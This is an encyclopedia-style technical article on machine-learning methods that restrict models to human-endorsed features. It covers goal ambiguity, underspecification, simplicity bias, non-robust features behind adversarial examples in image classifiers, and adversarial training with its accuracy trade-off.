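# Training methods that restrict learners to human-endorsed features

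## Goal ambiguity and three meanings of "human-endorsed"

Training methods that restrict learners to human-endorsed features are machine-learning techniques for controlling which cues a model uses, not just how often it is right. A model that learns from labelled examples will use any regularity that predicts the labels. Often several regularities predict them equally well, and the model's designers might reject some of these or be unable to perceive them. The methods intervene at different points. Adversarial training alters inputs slightly to fool the model and trains it to answer correctly anyway. Gradient penalties discourage sensitivity to parts of an input that a person has marked as irrelevant. Concept annotation ties a model's internal variables to ideas that people have labelled. Diversification trains several models that disagree, and a person then chooses one.

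Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give a medical example of the problem in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In one chest X-ray dataset, many images of patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier trained on those images can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, the ones it is meant to help. A feature is any function of the input that a model can use to predict, whether or not a person would have a name for it. The look of the collapsed lung is a core feature, which means the decision should be based on it. The drain is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change.

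Agents that learn by trial and error have the same problem with goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a small grid world where it earned a point for each apple, lost a point when a monster hit it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" produced much the same behaviour. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept favouring shields over apples, even though the reward was correct throughout. A better-known case is CoinRun, a platform game whose coin was always at the end of the training levels. Goal ambiguity is the extent to which hypotheses or goals that fit training equally well prescribe different behaviour on new inputs.

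### The hypotheses that survive training

The set of hypotheses that fit has had a name since Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy by discarding every candidate rule that an example contradicted. If $H$ is the set of hypotheses a learner can express, the version space is

$$V = \{h \in H : h(x) = y \text{ for every training example } (x, y)\}.$$

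Real data contain mistakes and real models rarely fit perfectly, so Lee and colleagues allow a small tolerance. Their ε-optimal set is $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon\}$, where $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the expected error of $f$ on the training distribution $p$. Because this expectation covers fresh samples from $p$ as well as the training examples, a held-out test set from the same source cannot distinguish between members of this set either.

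We can make the sizes concrete by adding one cue to Lee and colleagues' example of photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Each image then has three binary features: the animal, *a* (1 for a cow, 0 for a camel); the background, *b* (1 for grass, 0 for sand); and a coat texture too faint for anyone to see, *c* (1 if present, 0 if absent). Every cow in the training set stands on grass and has the texture, so its code is 111. Every camel stands on sand and lacks the texture, so its code is 000. The correct label is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel.

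Three binary features allow eight kinds of image. Training fixes the answer for two of them, and a rule may give either answer on each of the other six, so $2^6 = 64$ rules fit the training data perfectly. These include *a* alone, *b* alone, *c* alone, the majority vote of the three, and the rule that answers "cow" whenever an odd number of features equal 1. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) derives the same count for binary causal models in general, where the version space has $2^m$ members if $m$ cases are unobserved.

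Now forbid any use of *c*. Flipping the texture may no longer change the answer, so 110 must get the same answer as 111, and 001 the same as 000. The other four images form two pairs, cows on sand (101 and 100) and camels on grass (011 and 010), and each pair must share an answer. Two free choices remain, which makes four rules:

| Photograph | *a* | *b* | *a* AND *b* | *a* OR *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
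| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | camel | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | camel | camel |

If the learner may use only *a*, one rule survives, and it is the intended one.

Banning *c* cuts the number of possible rules from 64 to four, but it doesn't make them more likely to agree about a cow on sand. Two rules picked independently at random disagree about that photograph half the time, whether they come from the 64 or the four. The ban does reduce the number of labelled photographs needed to identify the right rule. Without it, six are needed, one for each unseen kind of image. With it, two are enough, a cow on sand and a camel on grass.

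### Why only disagreement on target data matters

Lee and colleagues use a second definition, which ignores differences between rules that appear only on images they will never be shown, since these don't matter in practice. Let $D$ be a set of target data, meaning inputs, usually unlabelled, from the new conditions in which the model will work. Two functions $f$ and $g$ belong to the same equivalence class if $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$. This is easy to check because it requires comparing finite lists of predictions rather than the functions' outputs on all possible images, which would be infeasible.

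In the cow-and-camel example, target data that contain $k$ of the unseen kinds of image divide the 64 rules into $2^k$ classes. If the only new kind is a textured cow on sand (101), there are two classes of 32 rules each, and one label is enough to choose between them. If the target data contain no new kinds, all 64 rules fall into one class, and it makes no difference which one the learner holds. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measures how well a dataset separates a shortcut from the truth by its "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which the shortcut rule and the true rule agree. When the ratio is 1, the two rules fit the data equally well. When it is 0.5 and there are two possible labels, the shortcut carries no information about the right answer.

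All this depends on target data that resemble what the model will meet. If the texture accompanies the animal in every natural photograph, *a* and *c* fall in one class and look interchangeable. Editing the texture out of a cow's coat separates them. A feature like this, which predicts well on ordinary data but can mislead the model after a small, specified change, is called a non-robust feature.

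More training data from the same source does not help. If two surviving rules disagree on a share $d$ of the new inputs, any rule the learner outputs must disagree with them on shares that add up to at least $d$. Either of the two could be the true rule, so the learner's worst-case error is at least $d/2$. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a bound of this form for every learner that only observes, at every sample size. On cows on sand and camels on grass, *a* and *b* disagree on every input, so $d = 1$ and no such learner can guarantee an error below $1/2$, the error rate of a coin toss.

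They also show the effect in trained networks. Each image held three handwritten digits, and the ink colour tracked whether each digit was large or small. Convolutional networks, a standard kind of image classifier, trained on 60,000 such images and made no errors on held-out ones. When the researchers changed one digit at a time, the networks departed from the shape-based answer on 26% of the edits because they had learned the colour rule. In a variant where one digit in ten had a random colour, more data did reduce the error, to 3%.

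D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same condition in production-grade systems. They define a training pipeline as underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from structural conflict, where a shortcut makes the model more accurate in training. One example of structural conflict is the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious skin lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may add information that the picture lacks, so the most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink. In an underspecified problem, the intended rule would score as well as its rivals, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the pipeline returns.

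Their experiment trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times, changing only the random seed. The resulting networks had nearly the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set, 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Pairs of them disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images but on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. Part of this increase is due to difficulty. The networks averaged only 26% accuracy on ObjectNet, and they already disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet images in the categories the two datasets share. Still, a stronger model pretrained on 300 million images showed the same pattern, with 6% disagreement on ImageNet and 25% on ObjectNet.

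### Simplicity bias

Retraining with new seeds explores only a small part of the version space, so D'Amour and colleagues present their results as a conservative indicator. Standard training, which only minimizes average prediction error on the training data, tends to find simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. They built composite images with a handwritten 0 above a car, or a 1 above a truck, so that either half could predict the label. A network that saw only the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy, but four standard architectures given the whole image used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the images left their outputs essentially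 unchanged, while shuffling the digits scrambled them. On synthetic data, this preference reduced accuracy, because networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored more complex ones that were always right. More recently, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports networks that learn from a few coarse components of an image although the fine detail predicts better.

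When does a learner give up a simple rule? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as a compressor that picks the predictor $p$ with the smallest total

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost, and $N$ is the number of training examples. Take Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds that mostly appear against matching backgrounds. The background rule is short but wrong about the exceptions, so with enough data the longer rule about the bird pays for itself. In the cow-and-camel example there are no exceptions. *D* is zero for all 64 rules, $N$ multiplies nothing, and the shortest rule wins however many photographs the designers collect.

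Simplicity bias can sometimes help. Under the same formula, a very large dataset can lead a learner to replace the bird rule with a longer, slightly more accurate one that exploits quirks of the training environments, and a preference for short rules delays that switch. But relying on this preference is risky. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that current explanations of why neural networks generalize appeal to a preference for simpler models among those that fit the training data perfectly, but no proof yet connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalization.

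The bias also makes alternative solutions harder to find. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained separately on one task can converge on effectively the same minimal solution. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a deliberate search for alternative models on METABRIC, a breast-cancer dataset. The search found three high-performing models whose profiles of important genes had no overlap with those of ten ordinary training runs. A biologist who had stopped at those ten runs would not have known that models relying on other genes could also perform well.

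### Three tests of endorsement

A human-endorsed feature is one that people accept as a legitimate basis for the decision. The methods test for this acceptance in three ways. Adversarial training uses a perturbation test, which a feature passes if it survives changes to the input that people do not notice. Gradient penalties and concept annotation use an annotation test, which a feature passes if an annotator marked it as relevant. Diversification uses a selection test, in which a person chooses a hypothesis after seeing where it differs from others. Lee and colleagues do this by labelling the target images on which the hypotheses disagree most, or by inspecting heat maps of the image regions that each hypothesis uses.

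The same feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. The background *b* passes the perturbation test because a viewer would notice if grass were changed to sand, but an annotator who is thinking about cows will reject it. Surgical ink is a clinical example, since it is plainly visible but is the wrong basis for a diagnosis.

For the texture *c*, both results are reversed. It fails the perturbation test by construction. But annotators usually mark regions of an image, and an outline around the cow includes the texture of its coat, so a model that relies only on *c* uses only the region the annotator marked.

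The selection test can also endorse *c*, because the person can only choose among the hypotheses offered and judge them on the images shown. Suppose training yields *b* and *c*, and the person checks them on an ordinary photograph of a cow on sand. *c* labels it "cow" and *b* labels it "camel", so the person keeps *c* and reasonably believes that it recognizes cows. If the candidates were instead *b* and *a* OR *b*, the same photograph would lead the person to keep *a* OR *b*, which labels every camel on grass a cow.

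Progress on one test also does not reliably carry over to another. When Shah and colleagues applied adversarial training to their synthetic datasets, the networks became somewhat more robust to adversarial attacks because they combined several simple features, but they still used none of the complex ones.

### Measuring ambiguity and cost

Disagreement on target data measures ambiguity directly. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines two measures of disagreement between a baseline classifier and all the competitors that perform almost as well. "Ambiguity", which has a narrower meaning in that paper, is the share of points on which at least one competitor contradicts the baseline. "Discrepancy" is the largest share on which any single competitor contradicts it. The paper computes both over training points, but they can also be computed on target data. With *a* as the baseline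 and the six unseen kinds of image equally common, both are 100% for the 64 rules and two thirds once *c* is forbidden. Nobody can list all the competitors for real networks, so researchers measure disagreement among a handful of trained models, which can badly understate the total.

Many experiments instead report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, usually the one in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues removed every photograph with a mismatched bird and background from the Waterbirds training set, so that background predicted the label perfectly. An ordinary ensemble of two networks then scored 34.8% on its worst group, which is below chance for two classes, as one would expect from a model that relies on the background. Their method, which trains two hypotheses to disagree and then chooses between them, scored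 82.4%.

Worst-group accuracy is only a proxy for ambiguity, because it measures only the hypothesis that somebody kept. The 82.4% is the score of the chosen hypothesis, though the discarded one was trained on the same labels. The measure also depends on somebody choosing the right groups. If the photographs are grouped by animal and background, the rule *c* scores 100% in all four groups as long as the texture follows the animal. A low score may also reflect hard images or too few of them. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten skin-condition classifiers that differed only in how part of the network was initialized. Chance could easily explain the variation between classifiers for a skin type with 109 test images, but the variation looked more systematic for another with 798.

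These methods can lower clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test inputs) and require extra labels and compute. Lee and colleagues' method takes roughly twice the time and memory of standard training per step, and in most of their experiments it used 16 labels from the target data as well as unlabelled images. If a shortcut carries real information about the label, as surgical ink does, a model that gives it up will do worse on data that still contain it. Accuracy need not fall when the problem is underspecified, because the intended rule already fits as well as any other.

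## Predictive features that people cannot see

The coat texture in the cow-and-camel example is imaginary, but real photographs seem to contain features like it. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model answer wrongly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that these errors arise from patterns that people cannot see, which predict the label on new images but which an adversary can reverse with a tiny change. If this is right, a ban on invisible features would remove useful information, but there may be nothing to ban if the errors are only defects in the models, as many researchers had thought.

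### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Their framework has two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. They write a feature as a real-valued function $f$, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is ρ-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho.$$

In plain terms, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

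$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes an adversary may make to $x$. Such a feature still agrees with the label on average after the most damaging permitted change to every input. A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but an adversary can turn it against the label:

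$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] < 0.$$

A feature such as the coat texture can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose a small image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and each is 0.004 above average when the texture is present and 0.004 below when it is absent. That difference is about one step on a 255-step colour scale, and independent random variation of about 0.1 in each value hides it from any viewer. Adding up every value's difference from average cancels most of the random variation, so the sign of the total identifies the animal about 99% of the time. After rescaling, the total is 0.91-useful. An adversary who shifts every value by 0.008 in the wrong direction changes the total's usefulness from 0.91 to −0.91.

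Standard training does not discourage a model from using this feature. The formal definition also covers features that do not fit the idea behind it. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for useful but fragile features in a simple linear model that separates frogs from trucks. None of the basic components of the images was both useful and fragile, but Goh could build features that were, either by adding up many weak, fragile components, as in the texture example, or by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. The definition covers both kinds, but in the second all the predictive information comes from the robust feature, so a ban would remove no evidence that is hidden from people.

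### Filtering the training images

Ilyas and colleagues could not edit features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter, assuming that it relies mainly on robust features. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and changed it step by step into an image $x_r$ that produced nearly the same output as $x$ in the network's last internal layer, $g$, by minimizing $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$. They gave $x_r$ the label of $x$. Because the starting image was chosen at random, whatever remained of it should not help to predict that label. They then trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the standard way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

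The results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy is accuracy when an adversary may alter each test image within a set limit. The larger limit here, 0.5, is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 0.009.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
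| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs of nine kinds of animal, but published those results only as a plot.

The third row shows that standard training does not produce fragile networks on every dataset. The control shows that the editing procedure did not cause the robustness. New networks with different architectures gave the same results, so the images do not merely encode the first network's weights. The control images mostly resemble the random starting image, so their labels look wrong to a person, yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of normal test images correctly.

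The robustness is partial and looks weaker under harder tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack, a more reliable method of finding adversarial examples. A network trained on robustified CIFAR-10 images kept only 12.4% accuracy when the attack could change each colour value by up to 4/255.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues' other two datasets isolate the invisible features. They chose a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. In one dataset they chose the target at random, so a photograph that still plainly showed a cat might be labelled "ship". In the other they always chose the next class on the list, so they labelled every cat "deer". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on normal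 photographs with correct labels.

| Labels in training | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on nine equally common classes.

When targets are random, an image's visible content is almost useless for predicting its label. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class of unaltered photographs. This rules out the theory that the alterations exploit only quirks of the first network, because a new network that learned only those quirks would fail on normal images.

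A small alteration can also slightly strengthen a visible feature. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on provably robust features. After training on the random-target set, the classifier reached 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images, so visible features could account for a fair part of the 63.3% result from that set. After training on the next-class set, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. Visible features in that set point to the wrong class, so a network that learned them would call a cat a deer. The 43.7% result from the next-class set is therefore much stronger evidence of predictive features that people cannot see than the higher 63.3% result.

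Two further checks support this conclusion. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the next-class alterations, the new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. A network learns the true classes from small alterations only if they come from a network that uses fragile features. The effect also held on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, where the random-target and next-class networks scored 55% and 44%, so it does not depend on peculiarities of the original test images.

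The same features could explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Hypotheses that inspection would not suggest

The next-class dataset is an extreme case of goal ambiguity. It fits both the rule "name the class that comes after the one you can see" and the rule "name the class whose faint pattern is present". A person studying the images would soon find the first rule but would have no way to think of the second. The two rules disagree on every normal image. For a normal photograph of a cat, the first gives "deer" and the second gives "cat". Networks trained on this dataset gave the second rule's answer 43.7% of the time and the first rule's 16.2%.

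In ordinary data the two kinds of feature agree, which makes the extra hypotheses harder to notice. With one invisible feature, the cow-and-camel example had 64 rules that fit the training data. A second invisible feature that also tracked the animal perfectly would raise the number of possible image codes from 8 to 16. The training data would still fix the answers for only two codes, leaving $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ rules that fit. Someone looking at the photographs would still see only an animal and a background, and would list the same four rules.

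Checking the labels does not help either. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) pointed out that an attacker could run the relabelling experiment in reverse, leaving every label correct and altering only the images, so that every training example would look right to a human reviewer. By the symmetry of the labels, a network trained on this data should give a class shifted by one from the correct class on 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 images.

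### Adversarial examples with no feature behind them

Nakkiran mainly argued that many adversarial examples involve no such feature. The usual way to make one is to follow the gradient of a network's loss towards the target class, which tends to add real features of that class. To avoid this, Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still gave the right answer. With changes of at most 8/255 per colour value, these alterations fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but carried over to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Standard attacks carried over 52.1% of the time.

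The relabelling experiment failed with the new alterations. A network trained on them with next-class labels scored 2.5% on the true labels of normal images and 75.9% on the shifted labels, so it had learned the visible rule. Even with standard attacks of this kind, Nakkiran's networks followed the visible rule more often than the invisible one, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The rule a network follows therefore depends on how the researcher makes the alterations, and the preference for invisible features that Ilyas and colleagues found is not universal.

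Nakkiran also built a task with no predictive features that people cannot see. The images were all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule solves this task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on 10,000 examples until it fitted nearly all of them, including those with wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The fragility came from overfitting, so banning features of the images could not have prevented it.

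In reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) said in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing defects in models will not eliminate them all. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this narrower claim, which is the one that matters for goal ambiguity. But the results do mean that fooling a network with a tiny change is not enough to show that it uses a feature people cannot see.

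### Features that depend on the training task, or on visible ones

Li and colleagues questioned whether the invisible features are really features. They trained networks on robustified images and on the control images using four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three use no labels: contrastive learning, which matches different views of one image; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves when trained on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods.

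They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues without refuting it. Training without labels gives a model little incentive to represent a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting labels. For a network trained with labels, the pattern is still predictive and still adds hypotheses to the version space. A ban on such features would therefore still have something to exclude, though changing the training task might remove some of them without an explicit ban.

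A ban is harder to define if the invisible features are parts of visible ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguished artifacts unrelated to the object from small patterns that belong to it, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To test which kind networks learn, they trained them on the relabelled images and tested them on robustified ones, in which only robust features should be useful. If the networks had learned separate artifacts, those trained on next-class labels should have scored below chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they scored between 21.8% and 25.4%, about twice the chance rate. On CIFAR-10, they scored much closer to chance, between 11.1% and 14.3% when the filtering used an adversarially trained network.

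On this account, a rule against fragile features would also discard some evidence from features that people endorse, such as the fine detail of a dog's nose.

### Interference inside the network

A different explanation locates the weakness in how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length one), then reading off feature $j$ gives

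$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $h$ is the network's internal state. The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. An adversary can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by only 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability, while adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they measured it indirectly. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate a model's activity into individual features,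 worked better on adversarially trained classifiers, as expected if those classifiers contained less interference. In the classifier's last stage, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the largest total, so they could recompute the true class after any change to the input. Networks with fewer dimensions than classes had adversarial examples, and the attacks closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks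 on one network worked on another 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features similarly.

Every input in that task is legitimate evidence, so there is no hidden cue to ban. The same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. A designer would have to change how the network stores its features, for instance by giving it more room to store them.

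It is less clear how far this explains real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but say it is not necessary. In image classifiers with ten classes, the overlaps predicted the pattern of attacks well when the last layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). The next-class experiment is also hard to explain by interference alone, because a new network learned from the alterations how to classify unaltered photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful internal computations, which a new network could learn from, but did not test this.

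### Separating features from bugs

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how often attacks exploit bugs in one network and how often they manipulate features. They compared the answers that other networks of the same design gave before and after an attack. A score near 0 means that the alteration barely changed those answers, so it exploited a bug in one network. A score of 1 means that it changed them as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class would. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each colour value could change by up to 1/255, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8/255. Bugs can be exploited with smaller changes, but attacks that are allowed slightly larger ones mostly manipulate features.

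The score relies on the assumption that a weakness shared by several networks comes from a feature of the data. Stevinson and colleagues' transfer results show that a shared storage pattern can also produce shared weaknesses, so some of the cases that Crawford and colleagues attribute to features may be interference. Their replication of Nakkiran's experiment gives the score some independent support. Networks trained on next-class alterations reached 33.4% accuracy on normal images with standard alterations and 7.8% with alterations designed not to transfer.

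The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours solutions whose error stays low when the network's weights shift slightly, cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the features harder to manipulate. The average change needed was 0.013 per colour value with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. A designer could therefore remove many bugs without removing the invisible features.

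Filtering the data did not reliably remove those features either. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on robustified CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy fell to 2.0% under attacks of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. More than 90% of the successful attacks on it scored above 0.1, which suggests that they exploited features rather than bugs. When the researchers used this network as a filter to make a second robustified dataset, the images looked much more like those an ordinary network produces. Standard training had apparently learned fragile features from images meant to contain only robust ones, so a designer who wants to exclude such features has to constrain the learner as well as the data.

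## Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

Adversarial training builds the constraint into the learner's objective. The designer trains the network on the slightly altered version of each image that causes the most error, instead of on the image itself, so relying on a feature that a tiny change can reverse raises the network's training error. The usual form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), and researchers in 2026 still use it as their baseline.

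### The min-max objective and the projected-gradient loop

The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for its loss (a measure of how wrong an answer is) and $S$ for the set of changes an adversary may make. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the results of that attack. If the final value is close to zero, almost no image has a permitted change that fools the network.

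Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks within $S$. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 8 on the 255-step scale, and treated each training image as follows:

1. Move the image to a random point within the limit.
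2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and change every colour value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 from its original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has taken seven steps.
5. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the final image, keeping the original label.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

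where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the pulling back. The attack takes seven gradient computations and the update takes one more. Standard training needs only the update, so adversarial training with these settings uses roughly eight times as much compute.

The procedure relies on two approximations. Step 5 assumes that improving the network on the attacked image also lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, guarantees this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The method also assumes that seven steps get close to the true worst case. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different points, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers.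 A much worse change to the image could still exist, though an attacker who follows gradients would be unlikely to find it.

Training against attacks that require less computation does not work as well. Networks trained against an attack that takes one large step learned to handle the narrow set of images it produces, but the multi-step attack still fooled them. Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack gave the same answer for every image, although standard training worked for them. On CIFAR-10, a network ten times wider than usual reached 95.2% accuracy with standard training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

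### What the perturbation set rules out

Human perception enters the method only through $S$. Mądry and colleagues chose $S$ to capture which images look alike to people, but no person looks at the altered images, and a cap on each colour value is a crude substitute for human judgement. For example, shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel changes many values by more than 8, but nobody would notice. Mądry and colleagues called better measures of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

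In the cow-and-camel example, an adversary can reverse the coat texture by shifting each colour value by about 2 on the 255-step scale, which is well inside the set of allowed changes. During training, the attack can turn the textured cow on grass (111) into an untextured one (110), which must still get the answer "cow", and can turn 000 into 001, which must still get "camel". The rule *c* fails both requirements, and 16 of the original 64 rules survive. Only four of the 16 ignore the texture everywhere, because the objective compares answers only near training photographs. A surviving rule may still use the texture to classify a cow on sand.

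The animal and the background both remain usable features, because no permitted change can turn a cow into a camel or grass into sand. Adversarial training therefore doesn't help determine whether *a* or *b* is the intended rule.

### A linear example of the trade-off

In the cow-and-camel example, giving up the texture does not reduce accuracy, because the animal alone predicts every label. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues built a task in which giving up fragile features necessarily reduces accuracy. Here is a version with specific numbers.

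Each label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. A hundred weak features each come from a normal distribution with mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 1, so each has the right sign only 62% of the time. Their average has mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 0.1. It has the wrong sign only when it misses its mean by more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time. Adding the strong feature with the best possible weighting raises accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

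An adversary that can shift every feature by up to 0.6 can move each weak feature's mean from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, the mean for the opposite class. The average is then right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without the adversary.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier avoids the choice. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

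$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 76% accurate under attack.

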